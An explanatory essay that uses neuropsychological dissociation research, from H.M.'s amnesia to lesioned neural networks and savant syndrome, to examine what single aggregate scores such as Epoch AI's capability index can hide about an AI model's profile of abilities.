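# What neuropsychological dissociations teach about measuring general capability in AI

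## How capability scores are built, and why brain injury bears on them

A capability score is a single number that summarises how well an artificial intelligence (AI) system does across many tests. Researchers use such scores to compare systems and to follow progress from year to year. But two systems with the same score may have quite different abilities, and a system with an unremarkable score may be very good at one particular thing. Neuropsychologists, who study how brain injury and disease affect thinking and behaviour, have faced a similar problem with people for more than a century. Some patients lose one ability but keep most of the others, so a single figure for overall ability describes them badly.

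### Benchmarks and plain averages

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, with a rule for marking the answers, that researchers use to compare AI models. In SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, models have to fix bugs in real software. Other benchmarks contain school mathematics problems or multiple-choice science questions. The score is usually a percentage.

Each benchmark can distinguish between models only within a limited range of ability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples. Any strong recent model would get nearly everything right on WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, so the test no longer separates strong models from each other. Early language models would all score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although some of those models were far better than others. The essay *a benchmark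 is a sensor* describes the resulting trade-off for a test of 1,000 questions. Questions of similar difficulty measure models near that level precisely but give almost no information about the rest. Spreading the questions across a wide range of difficulty covers more models, but the results are noisier because there are fewer questions at each level. A benchmark score also depends on more than one ability. For example, a coding test mostly measures coding, but skill at mathematics raises the score a little.

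A correlation is a number between −1 and +1 that describes how scores on two benchmarks relate. Suppose a hundred models take a mathematics test and a coding test. If the models that do well on one also do well on the other, the correlation is close to +1. If the mathematics score doesn't help predict the coding score, it is close to 0, and if models that do well on one tend to do badly on the other, it is negative. A correlation describes the group, so even when it is +0.9, one model among the hundred can be excellent at mathematics and very bad at coding.

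An aggregate score combines a system's results on many tests into one number, and a profile is the set of separate scores. The simplest aggregate is an average. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes a weighted average currently used by the company, which tests AI models independently. Version 5.0.1 of its Intelligence Index covers nine evaluations in four equally weighted categories (knowledge work, coding, science and general). Within a category the weights differ. A test built on long simulated office projects counts for 15% of the index, and a test of routine work in business software counts for 5%. These weights reflect a judgement about what matters, and a buyer who wanted a model for laboratory work could reasonably choose others. The company measures visual reasoning, speech and languages other than English separately, so a model could improve greatly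 at any of these without changing its index score.

A small invented case shows what an average loses.

| | Mathematics | Coding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Model B | 20% | 80% | 50% |

The two models have opposite profiles but the same aggregate score, and a third model with 50% on both tests would have that score too. Nobody who saw only the last column could tell the three apart, which could matter a good deal. If the second test measured skill at breaking into computer networks, for example, Model B would need precautions that Model A would not.

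A milder version of this occurs in real benchmarks. The office-project test in the Intelligence Index combines marks for task completion, quality of analysis and presentation. When Artificial Analysis (2026) ran it on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the combined rating was about 90 points higher than for the company's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Task completion and analysis had improved, but presentation had got worse.

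### Estimating ability and difficulty together

A plain average is fair only if every model is tested on the same benchmarks, and in practice they aren't. People testing new models skip the old, easy benchmarks, and nobody runs old models on all the new benchmarks. A weak model tested only on easy benchmarks might therefore average 90%, while a much stronger model tested only on hard ones might average 40%.

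Schools and examination boards faced this problem long ago, when pupils sat different papers, and dealt with it through item response theory, a family of statistical models that estimate each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty at the same time. Test-takers who sat different tests can be compared if the tests they took overlap. Suppose AI model P took tests 1 and 2, and model Q took tests 2 and 3. Test 2 gives a direct comparison of P with Q. Given that comparison, their other results show how hard tests 1 and 3 are, so a model that took only test 3 can be placed on the same scale.

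Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI progress, applies this idea to AI in its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets out a formula with three unknowns: each model's capability C, and each benchmark's difficulty D and slope α.

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

When a model's capability equals a benchmark's difficulty, the exponent is zero, so the expected score is 50%. The expected score rises with capability, and the curve flattens near 0% and 100%. The slope sets how fast the score rises. WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same estimated difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A model with a capability of 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, while a model at 150 should score 59% and 72%. To go from 20% to 80%, a model needs about 35 more points of capability on WeirdML and about 13 on ARC-AGI. Benchmarks with steeper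 slopes therefore separate models of similar capability better, as long as those models' capabilities are close to the benchmark's difficulty.

Nobody observes C, D or α directly, so a computer searches for the values that make the predicted scores as close as possible to the models' actual scores. Ho and colleagues, most of them at Epoch AI, did this with 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They started every capability and difficulty at zero and adjusted them to minimize the squared errors. They used no information about the models' release dates or how much computing power went into them.

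Ho and colleagues' method differs from classic item response theory in that it uses average benchmark scores, the only data they had, instead of right and wrong answers to individual questions. As they point out, this makes the result depend on how people group questions into benchmarks. If someone split a benchmark into two halves of equal difficulty, its questions would count about twice as much, even though no model's answers had changed.

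The fit does not determine the scale's zero point or units. Adding 10 points to every capability and every difficulty would leave all the predictions unchanged, and the units can be stretched in a similar way. Epoch AI therefore sets the scale with two fixed points, much as the Celsius scale uses the freezing and boiling of water. It gives 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in 2024, and 150 to OpenAI's GPT-5. A score of 150 therefore does not mean 15% more capability than 130, and there is no highest possible score. Epoch AI lists GPT-5 as the record holder in August 2025, Gemini 3 Pro at 153 that November and GPT-5.5 Pro at about 162 in April 2026. Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174 in November 2026, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

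The index drew on about 39 benchmarks at its launch in 2025. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* now lists 59, with scores for 264 models. Before fitting the index, Epoch AI rescales multiple-choice tests so that random guessing earns zero. If a model has several results on a benchmark under different settings, Epoch AI uses the highest. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to be included. Since November 2026 the calculation has been Bayesian, so it gives each model a central estimate and a range of plausible values. The change moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by only about one point on average.

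This method handles missing tests and unequal difficulty, but it still gives Models A and B the same score. Suppose that the mathematics and coding benchmarks both have a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1. We would then expect a model with a capability of about 164 to score 80% on either test, and a model at about 136 to score 20%. The formula allows each model only one capability value, and the best value for both A and B is 150. That value predicts 50% on each test, which is wrong by 30 percentage points every time.

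### How much one number leaves out

Real models are less lopsided than that, and a single number describes them quite well. Ho and colleagues write that "of course" one number cannot cleanly capture capability, but that they assumed it could for simplicity. They then tested the assumption. Their predictions accounted for an average of 81% of the variation between models on benchmarks with more than 40 scores, and 71% on benchmarks with more than 25. They had used those same scores to make the estimates, which makes the fit look better than it would on new scores.

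A better test of the capability score is whether it predicts a separate measure. Ho and colleagues compared it with the time horizon used by the evaluation organisation METR, which is the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long a person would need. They fitted a line on about 60% of the models and tested it on the rest. The capability score accounted for 85% of the variation in time horizons (on a logarithmic scale), compared with a median of 62% for the single benchmarks that had enough data to test. Combining many tests evidently picks up something that most single tests measure poorly.

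The remaining errors are partly noise, but some have a pattern. In Ho and colleagues' data, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on SWE-bench Verified than its capability score predicted. On GeoBench, a test that uses images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Google's Gemini models did better. Ho and colleagues treat this as weak evidence that the companies train for different things. A principal component analysis, which finds the few dimensions along which scores vary most, also found a second dimension besides general capability in nearly the same data.

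Epoch AI now publishes scores for some individual fields alongside its general capability score. *Domain-specific ECI* describes the method, which keeps the benchmark difficulties and slopes from the general index and re-estimates each model's capability using only the benchmarks in one field. A model with a general score of 155 and a mathematics score of 160 does as well at mathematics as expected for a general score of 160, but less well elsewhere. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports the pattern in its title for most generations of Claude, though the mathematics gap was within one point for two recent models, Opus 4.6 and 4.7.

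Such differences can reverse a ranking. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, put Astra at 166 overall and Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. Astra scored a record 170 in mathematics but trailed Fable in software engineering, 164 to 167. These gaps are small relative to the uncertainty. Epoch AI's interval for GPT-5.5 Pro, for example, ran from about 159 to 165, and a score for one field can rest on as few as two benchmarks. Overall scores also change, and Astra's had risen to 169 by November. One such comparison is therefore weak evidence of a real difference in profile, but the same tilt has appeared across many generations of Claude, which is better evidence.

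An aggregate can also miss a skill because hardly any of its tests measure it. The general index contains almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, and Epoch AI had to add 34 to produce a separate score for that field. A model could therefore become much better at attacking computer systems while its general score barely changed, unless other skills improved at the same time. Epoch AI warns that highly specialised models may get low scores despite being very capable in their own field. It compares the index to an IQ test, which is also meant to measure a broad ability rather than particular skills.

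A high score also doesn't guarantee competence at ordinary work. The index compares models with each other and has no human level marked on it. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including the two with the highest ECI of any model, on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI sets for an employee.

### Why neuropsychology is relevant

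Neuropsychologists have always had to deal with uneven profiles of ability. A stroke can leave someone barely able to speak but still able to find the way home and recognise every face. Averaged over many tests, that patient's decline might look mild. An average can also hide the one outstanding skill of a savant whose general ability is low. Over the past century, the field has developed strict rules for what one may conclude from such cases. A patient who fails one test and passes another may simply have found the first test harder, so researchers look for another patient with the opposite pattern. They call the pair a double dissociation.

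Findings about which human abilities are separate may not hold for AI models. Much of neuropsychology's methods should carry over more easily, because they concern what can be inferred from a pattern of test scores, and that problem is the same for patients and AI models.

It is easy to confuse whether abilities are separable with whether a single factor describes them well. Abilities are separable if a person or a model can have one without the other, or lose one and keep the other. A single factor describes them well if scores across a large group are so closely correlated that one number predicts most of them. In people, psychologists call that number the general factor, or g. Both can be true of the same abilities. For example, people with long arms tend to have long legs, so a single figure for body size predicts both rather well, but a person can still lose a leg and keep both arms.

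A few well-studied cases can show that two abilities are separable, even if such cases are rare. But whether one factor describes a group well depends on correlations across all its members, and one odd model among 264 would hardly change them. The good fit that Ho and colleagues found is therefore evidence about the models they studied as a group, and it doesn't rule out that a particular model, perhaps one nobody has built yet, could have a dangerous skill far above its general level.

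## What single and double dissociations show

A single dissociation occurs when a patient is impaired on one task but not on another. If a second patient shows the opposite pattern, the dissociation is double, which is much stronger evidence that the tasks depend on different things. Even so, a double dissociation supports a narrower conclusion than many researchers once thought.

### Teuber's definition

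The term "double dissociation" comes from the psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber. His 1955 review discussed the temporal lobes, the parts of the brain behind the temples. Damage to both makes it harder to tell things apart by sight, and Teuber wanted to know whether these areas serve vision in particular or have a more general job.

Suppose a patient with temporal lobe damage can no longer tell shapes apart by sight but can still do so by touch. Perhaps the temporal lobes deal with sight and not with touch. But they might deal with both, and sight might simply be more vulnerable to the damage. Teuber argued that better evidence would come from a second patient, with damage elsewhere in the brain and the opposite problem. The philosopher Martin Davies, in *Double Dissociation* (2010), sets out the resulting definition:

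- Patient A performs normally on task I (such as telling things apart by touch) but is impaired on task II (such as telling them apart by sight).
- Patient B, whose lesion is in a different place, is impaired on task I but performs normally on task II.

Many later researchers dropped the condition about the lesion's location, because they were studying the components of the mind and not where they are in the brain. Teuber overstated the case when he called a double dissociation "what is needed for conclusive proof". The neuropsychologist Lawrence Weiskrantz pointed out in 1968 that the conclusion does not follow logically, and he later described the inference as "a pragmatic argument, but no less valuable for that".

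"Impaired" usually means scoring below the normal range, for example more than two standard deviations below the average, as roughly 2% of healthy people do. A patient who scored just above this cut-off on one task and just below it on the other would seem to have a dissociation, even though the two scores were almost the same. Researchers therefore also use statistical tests designed for single cases to check that the gap between the two scores is larger than chance would produce.

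### H.M., whose IQ rose after he lost his memory

*Loss of Recent Memory After Bilateral Hippocampal Lesions* (Scoville and Milner, 1957) describes the best-known single dissociation, that of a patient called H.M. His epileptic seizures got worse despite heavy medication, and eventually he could not work. In 1953, the surgeon William Scoville removed the inner part of both of H.M.'s temporal lobes, reaching back about 8 cm from their tips. Scoville and Milner thought that operations of this extent probably destroyed the front two-thirds of the hippocampus, a structure deep in each temporal lobe, along with some neighbouring tissue.

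The seizures became less disabling, but H.M. could no longer form lasting memories of what happened to him. When Brenda Milner's team examined him in April 1955, he gave the date as March 1953 and his age as 27, although he was 29. He had talked to another doctor just before entering the room but denied that anyone had spoken to him. Once he turned to a new task, he could not recall the previous one or recognise it when the examiners repeated it. He had also lost some memories from the three years before the operation, but his memories of early life seemed normal.

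H.M.'s intelligence was unharmed. His IQ was 104 in August 1953 and 112 in 1955, and a long series of tests found nothing wrong with his perception, abstract thinking or reasoning. But he scored 67 on the Wechsler Memory Scale, which gives a "memory quotient" comparable with IQ. In a test of learning, he got none of the hard word pairs right, and practice did not help. Other patients in the same paper had similar operations, usually as a treatment for severe mental illness.

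| Patient | IQ after the operation | Memory quotient |
|---|---|---|
| H.M. | 112 | 67 |
| D.C. | 122 | 70 |
| M.R. | 123 | 81 |
| I.S. (hippocampus spared) | 122 | 125 |

By comparison, the surgeon removed less tissue from I.S.'s brain and left the hippocampal region alone. I.S. had an excellent memory despite a long psychosis, repeated electroshock treatment and accidental damage to the brainstem.

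H.M. is a clear case of a summary score missing a severe deficit. His IQ rose eight points after the operation, so anyone who tracked only that score would have concluded that the operation had not harmed him and might have helped. The rise may mean little, since people often do better when they retake a test. IQ tests did include a memory task, in which the patient repeats digits read out by the examiner, but this only requires holding information for a few seconds, which H.M. could still do. He managed six digits forwards and five backwards.

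H.M.'s memory deficit is obvious only when his test scores are viewed separately. Adding a proper memory test to the average would have done little to reveal it. If the overall score had been the plain average of ten tests, with H.M. scoring 112 on nine of them and 67 on the memory test, it would have been 107.5, still higher than his IQ before the operation.

### When one task simply needs more

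A single dissociation may only mean that one task is harder than the other, and researchers must rule this out before they conclude that the tasks rely on separate abilities. Tim Shallice, a British neuropsychologist, gave the example of a patient who can read common words but not rare ones. Rare words are harder to read, so this pattern is not evidence that the brain has a separate system for them. Shallice called this kind of apparent dissociation a resource artefact.

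Suppose that reading depends on a single system, that a healthy reader's system has 100 units of some resource, and that common words need 30 units and rare words need 70. A patient left with 50 units after a stroke could still read common words but not rare ones. With 80 units the patient could read both, and with 20 units neither. No amount of the resource would let someone read rare words but not common ones.

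Chater and Ganis (1991), in *Double Dissociation and Isolable Cognitive Processes*, compare this to walking and running. Many people can walk normally but hardly run at all, because running demands more of the same legs and lungs. Presumably nobody can run but not walk. Brain damage can produce the same one-sided pattern. Davies cites 1930 experiments in which the psychologist Karl Lashley destroyed parts of rats' brains. Damage to more than 15% of the cortex, wherever it was, seriously impaired the rats' ability to run a complex maze, but they could run a simpler maze even after losing up to 50%. A rat that had lost 30% would therefore have shown a dissociation between the two mazes.

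H.M.'s case was open to a similar doubt. Most psychologists in the 1960s believed that information had to go through short-term memory to reach long-term memory. If so, long-term memory requires everything that short-term memory requires and more, so it is no surprise that an injury can damage long-term memory alone. The same theory implied that an injury could not damage short-term memory and leave long-term memory intact.

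Elizabeth Warrington then found a patient, K.F., with the opposite pattern to H.M.'s. After a severe head injury, K.F. could repeat only the first of two digits, but he learned and retained new material normally. When Warrington first suggested this to Shallice, he told her that it was "theoretically impossible", but they later published the case together. H.M. and K.F. form a double dissociation, which persuaded many researchers that information can enter long-term memory without passing through the short-term store for spoken words. Researchers have since applied the same logic to many other pairs of abilities, including language and reasoning.

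### Why a crossover rules out a single scale

The strongest form of double dissociation is a crossover, in which patient A does better than patient B on task I and B does better than A on task II. A short proof shows that no single resource can produce a crossover.

We assume that performance on both tasks depends on one resource, and that having more of it never lowers a score. Patients A and B have amounts r(A) and r(B) of the resource, f is the curve that turns resource into a score on task I, and g is the curve for task II.

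1. A beats B on task I, so f(r(A)) > f(r(B)).
2. If A had no more of the resource than B, A's score on task I could not be higher. So r(A) > r(B).
3. More of the resource never lowers a score on task II, so g(r(A)) ≥ g(r(B)).

A therefore cannot do worse than B on task II. If A does worse, at least one of the assumptions is false. The proof holds for curves of any shape and tasks of any difficulty, so differences in difficulty cannot explain a crossover.

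A double dissociation requires that patient A does better than patient B on task I, and that B does better than A on task II. It isn't enough that A does better on task I than on task II while B does the reverse, because Shallice showed that a single resource can produce this pattern. The scores that Epoch AI's formula predicts on WeirdML and ARC-AGI are an example. The model with a capability of 140 does better on WeirdML (39%) than on ARC-AGI (25%), and the model at 150 does better on ARC-AGI (72%) than on WeirdML (59%). The stronger model still scores higher on both benchmarks, and one capability value for each model accounts for all four scores. If the weaker model had scored 80% on WeirdML, with the other scores unchanged, each model would have beaten the other on one benchmark, and no pair of capability values could explain that.

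So a crossover refutes the idea that both tasks measure positions on one shared scale, if certain conditions hold. The lead in each direction must be real. If A leads by three points on a test whose scores vary by five points from one day to the next, the lead may be noise. The proof also assumes that f and g are the same for everyone, but a patient who had read aloud for a living might get more out of the same damaged reading system than one who seldom read.

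The condition that more of a resource never lowers performance can also fail. Dunn and Kirsner (1988), in *Discovering Functionally Independent Mental Processes*, pointed out that a single process can produce both single and double dissociations. For example, a more cautious person makes fewer errors but finishes fewer questions, so if two people differ only in caution, one will score higher on accuracy and the other on speed. Dunn and Kirsner proposed a stricter test, the reversed association, which requires scores on two tasks to rise together in one comparison and move in opposite directions in another. If people differed only in caution, accuracy and speed would always move in opposite directions, so they could never produce a reversed association.

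In *Beyond Existence*, Kadlec and van Rooij worked out which assumptions each pattern needs to reject a single process. If the process affects both tasks in the same direction, an ordinary crossover is enough. If the directions are unknown but never change, researchers need a reversed association. Even a reversed association does not establish that two processes vary independently. Suppose that one process has strength p and a second has strength −p². Let the score on task I be their sum, p − p², and the score on task II be p. As p goes from 0.2 to 0.4, both scores rise. As it goes from 0.6 to 0.8, the score on task II rises but the score on task I falls from 0.24 to 0.16. The scores show a reversed association even though the strength of the first process completely determines the strength of the second.

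### From a crossover to separate modules

Neuropsychologists usually want to infer from a double dissociation that the healthy mind has separate modules, meaning components that work more or less independently. This goes further than concluding that one scale is not enough.

Reading aloud is the standard example of a double dissociation. Some patients with brain damage can read regular words such as "mint", and invented ones such as "slint", but pronounce "pint" as if it rhymed with "mint". Others read "mint" and "pint" correctly but cannot pronounce "slint". Many researchers concluded from this pattern that people have two routes from print to speech, one that looks up whole words and one that converts letters into sounds by rule.

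1. *Modularity:* the normal mind consists of somewhat independent components.
2. *Subtractivity:* brain damage can weaken or remove components and the connections between them, but it does not add new ones, and the undamaged components go on working as before.
3. *Universality:* all healthy people have the same components, connected in the same way, even if some people's work better than others'.
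4. Patient A cannot read irregular words but reads invented ones normally. The simplest explanation is that A's injury damaged something that only irregular words need.
5. Patient B has the opposite pattern, so B's injury probably damaged something that only invented words need.
6. A and B had the same components before they were injured. The healthy reading system therefore has at least one component specific to each task.

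Without subtractivity, A's performance might depend on new components the brain built after the injury, and would reveal little about healthy reading. A patient who learns a workaround does not necessarily violate this assumption, because the workaround may use old components in a new way. Without universality, A and B might have read differently even before their injuries, and nobody could combine their cases to draw a conclusion about other people.

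Davies adds that two components might be separate in function but spread through the same tissue. Almost any injury would then damage both, and no dissociation would appear. So researchers who look for a double dissociation and fail to find one cannot conclude that the two abilities depend on a single system.

### Double dissociations without modules

The weak step in the argument is inferring that a patient who fails only one task has lost something that only that task needs. Several critics have shown other ways a patient could fail only that task.

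In *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?*, Chater compares double dissociations to food allergies. One person can eat peanuts but not prawns, and another can eat prawns but not peanuts. People digest both foods with the same system, apart from some small chemical differences, so it would be a mistake to infer separate digestive systems from the allergies. Two mental tasks might likewise share nearly all their processes and still show an equally sharp double dissociation.

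A double dissociation can also occur when neither task has a component of its own. Suppose two components, M1 and M2, both contribute to both tasks. Task I needs M1 to work at 80% of its capacity or better and M2 at 30%, and task II needs the reverse. If an injury cuts M1 to 50%, the patient fails only task I, and if it cuts M2 to 50%, the patient fails only task II. No single scale could describe both patients, but this does not contradict the crossover proof, which concerns a single resource rather than two.

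Chater and Ganis showed that the inference can go wrong even when a system has separate parts. They took a simple electronic memory circuit with seven components, which can either repeat each signal it receives or hold on to one signal and ignore the rest, and simulated damage to it in every way they could. Five lesions abolished only repeating, nine abolished only holding, and 16 abolished both. At the level where the circuit divides into larger parts, one part lets signals in and the other stores them, and both parts are involved in repeating and holding. A neuropsychologist with these results would probably draw a diagram with one module for repeating and another for holding, neither of which exists in the circuit.

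Van Orden, Pennington and Stone (2001), in *What do double dissociations prove?*, object to the whole practice of looking for dissociations, arguing that researchers who do so have already assumed that the mind is modular. Real patients usually have several problems at once, so researchers must decide which ones disqualify a patient from counting as a "pure" case. Rival theories set different criteria, which leads to an endless search for purer cases. This is a fair complaint about how the field has sometimes worked, but it is less damaging to a well-measured crossover, which is evidence against a single scale whether or not the patients are pure cases.

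The most influential objection came from connectionists, who model the mind with artificial neural networks. In these networks, many simple units pass signals to each other along connections whose strengths change during training. In *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* (1998), Juola and Plunkett trained networks to turn 2,280 nouns into plurals and 946 verbs into past tenses. Each network used the same 200 internal units for regular words like "house" and irregular ones like "mouse". They then damaged one trained network 1,065 times, each time removing a random 3% of the connections from the intact version.

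The damage was equally severe every time, but its effects varied widely. For each type of word, performance formed a lopsided bell curve, with most damaged networks near the middle and a few far out on either side. Some networks did well on irregular nouns and badly on regular verbs, and others did the opposite. These were true crossovers, even though the network had no separate routes. Juola and Plunkett suggested that something similar may happen in hospitals, where most patients with head injuries have no striking pattern of symptoms and researchers write up the few who do.

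*Double Dissociation in Artificial Neural Networks* (Bullinaria and Chater, 1993) had found the effect in much smaller networks. These learned to copy a string of eight binary digits, except in certain cases where they had to flip the last three. Removing one connection caused errors on 50% of the exceptions but only 0.4% of the ordinary strings. Removing a different one caused errors on 41.5% of the ordinary strings and none of the exceptions.

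Such results may not fully extend to larger systems. In a small network, a single connection can matter so much that damage has erratic effects. Bullinaria reports in *Dissociation in Connectionist Systems* that as networks grow and spread the work over more units, the double dissociations turn into single ones, in which items learned later or less thoroughly are impaired first. A later experiment by Plunkett and Stephan Bandelow partly supports this. They made 13,720 random lesions in a similar word network, each removing 1% of its connections. By their strictest definition, 126 of the damaged networks kept regular verbs and lost irregular ones, and only one did the reverse, which is technically still a double dissociation.

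Damaging a network in two different places can produce a double dissociation even when both places serve both tasks. The psychologist David Plaut built a network that read words through their meanings and used all its connections for both concrete and abstract words. Removing 20% of the connections that form a first guess at a word's meaning mainly impaired the reading of abstract words. Removing 70% of the connections that refine the guess impaired concrete words more. Bullinaria accepts this result, and Malharin and Magnuson (2023), in *Double dissociations emerge in a “flat” attractor network*, have since reported double dissociations in a related type of network. Separate modules are therefore one of several possible causes of a double dissociation.

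### Davies's reply

Davies accepts all this but denies that it defeats neuropsychology. The critics refute the rule that a double dissociation implies separate modules, but Davies argues that careful researchers never relied on that rule. They used inference to the best explanation, as other scientists do. Similarly, a suspect's fingerprints on a safe can be evidence of guilt without logically proving it. The evidence supports one explanation to the extent that it is more likely under that explanation than under the others.

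Bayes' theorem makes this precise. Call the single-route theory T1, the two-route theory T2 and the double dissociation DD.

Pr(T2 given DD) / Pr(T1 given DD) = [Pr(DD given T2) / Pr(DD given T1)] × [Pr(T2) / Pr(T1)]

The last term is how plausible one theory was relative to the other before the new evidence. The term before it, the likelihood ratio, measures how much the evidence should change those odds. From Plunkett and Bandelow's results, Davies estimates the probability of a double dissociation in a single-route network at about 1.3 in a million. This is the chance that one of two randomly picked damaged networks has the common pattern and the other has the rare one. Finding a double dissociation would favour two routes if two-route networks produced them more often than that.

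Davies also works through an imaginary brain with only two locations. Under the single-route theory, a double dissociation has a probability of 0.001. Under the two-route theory, the routes have an even chance of being in different locations. If they are, two patients with lesions in different places will show a double dissociation with probability 0.1, and two patients with lesions in the same place never will. Otherwise, both routes are spread over the whole brain, and the probability is again 0.001. When nobody knows where the lesions are, the average probability under the two-route theory is 0.0255, which gives a likelihood ratio of 25.5 in favour of two routes. Someone who had thought a single route ten times as likely as two should now favour two routes by about 2.5 to 1, while someone who had thought it a hundred times as likely should still favour a single route by about 4 to 1.

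If doctors also find that the lesions are in different places, the ratio rises to 50.5, so Teuber's original condition does add evidence. But this gain depends on each route being in the same place in both patients. If the locations were just as likely to be swapped in one patient as not, knowing where the lesions were would add nothing.

The reply rebuts the claim that double dissociations mean nothing. It is less reassuring about published cases, because the figure of 1.3 in a million applies to a random pair, and a researcher who could search all 13,720 damaged networks for a matching pair would certainly find one. A double dissociation is therefore weaker evidence the more patients the researchers looked at before finding it, and they don't always know that number. It also helps to know how common each half of the pattern is. Plunkett and Bandelow argue that a single route tends to produce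 one kind of failure far more often than the other, as theirs did, while two separate routes could produce both about equally often.

### Which assumptions hold for AI models

Universality is the least plausible assumption behind the inference to modules for AI models. Companies build their models to different designs and train them on different data, so the models aren't damaged versions of one normal model. Even networks of identical design can turn out differently. Juola and Plunkett trained five from different random starting points and got five different sets of connection strengths. If one company's model is better at mathematics and another's is better at coding, that reveals very little about the components inside either.

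Copies of a single model are identical, unlike any two patients a neurologist has studied. A researcher can therefore disable one part in one copy and a different part in another, knowing that the two were the same beforehand. Researchers have begun to do this with large language models, which are much larger than the networks that Juola and Plunkett damaged.

Subtractivity also holds for such copies if the researcher tests them straight after the damage, but it can fail after further training. Bullinaria and Chater found that when a network had barely enough units for its task, retraining after damage could create, remove or reverse dissociations. Networks with units to spare recovered completely. A model that its developer has trained further to remove an unwanted skill is therefore not just the old model minus a part. Whether each model is modular remains an open question that test scores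 alone cannot settle.

The crossover argument rests on far fewer assumptions. It applies whether or not the models have modules or have been damaged. It does require that each test depend on capability in the same way for every model, which Epoch AI's index assumes by giving each benchmark one difficulty and one slope. A reliable crossover between two models would show that this description is wrong for at least one of them. GPT-6 Astra led in mathematics and Claude Fable 5.1 led in software engineering, which would be an example if the gaps between their scores were larger than the uncertainty.

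A crossover may still have an uninteresting cause. One model may have been trained on questions much like those in one of the tests. Another may score badly on a hacking test because it refuses to try, in which case the test has measured its willingness rather than its skill. Chance is a bigger problem than it was with patients because there are so many comparisons to search. Epoch AI's 264 models form 34,716 pairs, and its 59 benchmarks form 1,711 pairs. If every model had taken every benchmark, there would be more than 59 million combinations to check, and noise alone would produce many crossovers.

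A crossover would be much harder to dismiss if someone predicted it in advance and then found it again on new questions. That would also be enough for judging danger, because it would show that a model with a low aggregate score can be better at breaking into computer networks than a model with a high one, whether or not hacking has a separate module.

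## Savant skills in people and uneven skills in AI

H.M. lost one ability and kept the others, whereas people with savant syndrome have a developmental disability or brain damage, and often a low IQ, but are remarkably good at one thing. In *The savant syndrome*, the psychiatrist Darold Treffert (2009) retells the early case of Thomas Fuller, who according to a doctor of the time understood hardly anything more difficult than counting. When asked to convert an age of 70 years, 17 days and 12 hours into seconds, Fuller took a minute and a half to give the right answer, 2,210,500,800, which included the 17 leap days.

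This is the human profile closest to that of an AI system with an ordinary aggregate score and one exceptional skill. Some writers on AI use the word "savant" for such systems.

### High for the person, or high for anyone

The psychologist Robyn Young (1995), in *Savant syndrome*, follows Treffert in calling savants "talented" if their skill is far above what their general ability would predict and "prodigious" if it is far above what almost anyone can do. Splinter skills, such as memorising number plates, sports results or the sounds of vacuum cleaner motors, rank below both. Young studied 51 people and rated 12 as prodigious, 20 as talented and 19 as having splinter skills. Treffert's threshold for prodigious savants was very high, and he thought that probably fewer than 100 known ones were alive in 2009.

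A skill can stand out in a person's profile and still be modest. *Interests and Strengths in Autism, Useful but Misunderstood* (Courchesne, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) describes C.A., an autistic teenager whose overall IQ was at the 3rd percentile. He could work out weekdays from dates, which most people cannot do, but he wasn't especially good at it. Similarly, a weak AI model might be much better at hacking than its general level predicts and still be too poor at it to do any harm.

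Estimates of how common savant skills are vary with the standard researchers use and whom they ask. The usual figure of one autistic person in ten comes from a 1978 survey by Bernard Rimland, in which the parents of 531 out of 5,400 autistic children reported special abilities. *Prevalence of Clinically and Empirically Defined Talents and Strengths in Autism* lists several later studies. Howlin and colleagues (2009) asked the parents of 93 autistic adults, counted only skills above both the person's own general level and that of other people the same age, and found that 26% had a talent. When they also counted high scores on parts of an IQ test, in a larger group of 137, the figure was 28.5%. Bennett and Heaton asked the parents of 125 autistic children and young people about skills that were outstanding given the child's own level, and 42% had one.

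Parents may overestimate their children's skills. Beate Hermelin, a psychologist who spent 20 years testing savants, estimated that only one or two in 200 autistic people have savant skills. These skills are even rarer among people with other intellectual disabilities. A survey of 583 institutions found them in 1.4 residents per 1,000. But these other disabilities are more common than autism, so Treffert estimates that about half of all savants are autistic.

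*Savant Syndrome* (Treffert, 2013) reports that most savants have an IQ between 50 and 70, though a few score 125 or more. Some of the low scores are misleading because IQ tests rely heavily on language. The savant C.A. scored at the 2nd percentile for verbal comprehension but at the 27th for fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems). Leslie Lemke, a blind pianist, had a measured IQ of 58, based only on the verbal questions because the others required sight. At 14 he played Tchaikovsky's first piano concerto after hearing it once. A savant's "low general ability" may therefore itself be an average of uneven abilities.

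Savant skills nearly always fall into five areas: music, art, calendar calculation, mathematics, and mechanical or spatial skills. Treffert adds that an exceptional memory for the subject always accompanies them. For *Savant syndrome has a distinct psychological profile in autism* (2018), Hughes, Ward and colleagues surveyed 44 autistic adults who said they had a skill beyond the abilities of the general population. Participants could name more than one skill. Memory was named by 26, mathematics by 16, art by 16, absolute pitch (naming a note by ear) by 12, and calendar calculation by only three. Nobody tested these claims. The researchers invited only people who could consent independently, so the group was probably less disabled than the patients in the classic case reports.

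### How calendar calculation works

Calendar calculators can say what day of the week a date fell on, for example that 18 September 1990 was a Tuesday. The calendar is so regular that this skill depends mostly on knowing a few facts about it, although it seems to require either extraordinary arithmetic or a vast memory.

- The 1st, 8th, 15th, 22nd and 29th of a month all fall on the same weekday.
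- Some months match. In any year that isn't a leap year, February, March and November all begin on the same weekday, and so do January and October.
- An ordinary year is 52 weeks and one day long, so a date moves forward by one weekday each year, or by two if a 29 February comes in between.
- A year can begin on any of seven weekdays and may or may not be a leap year, so there are only 14 different calendars.
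- The sequence of calendars usually repeats every 28 years and always repeats every 400.

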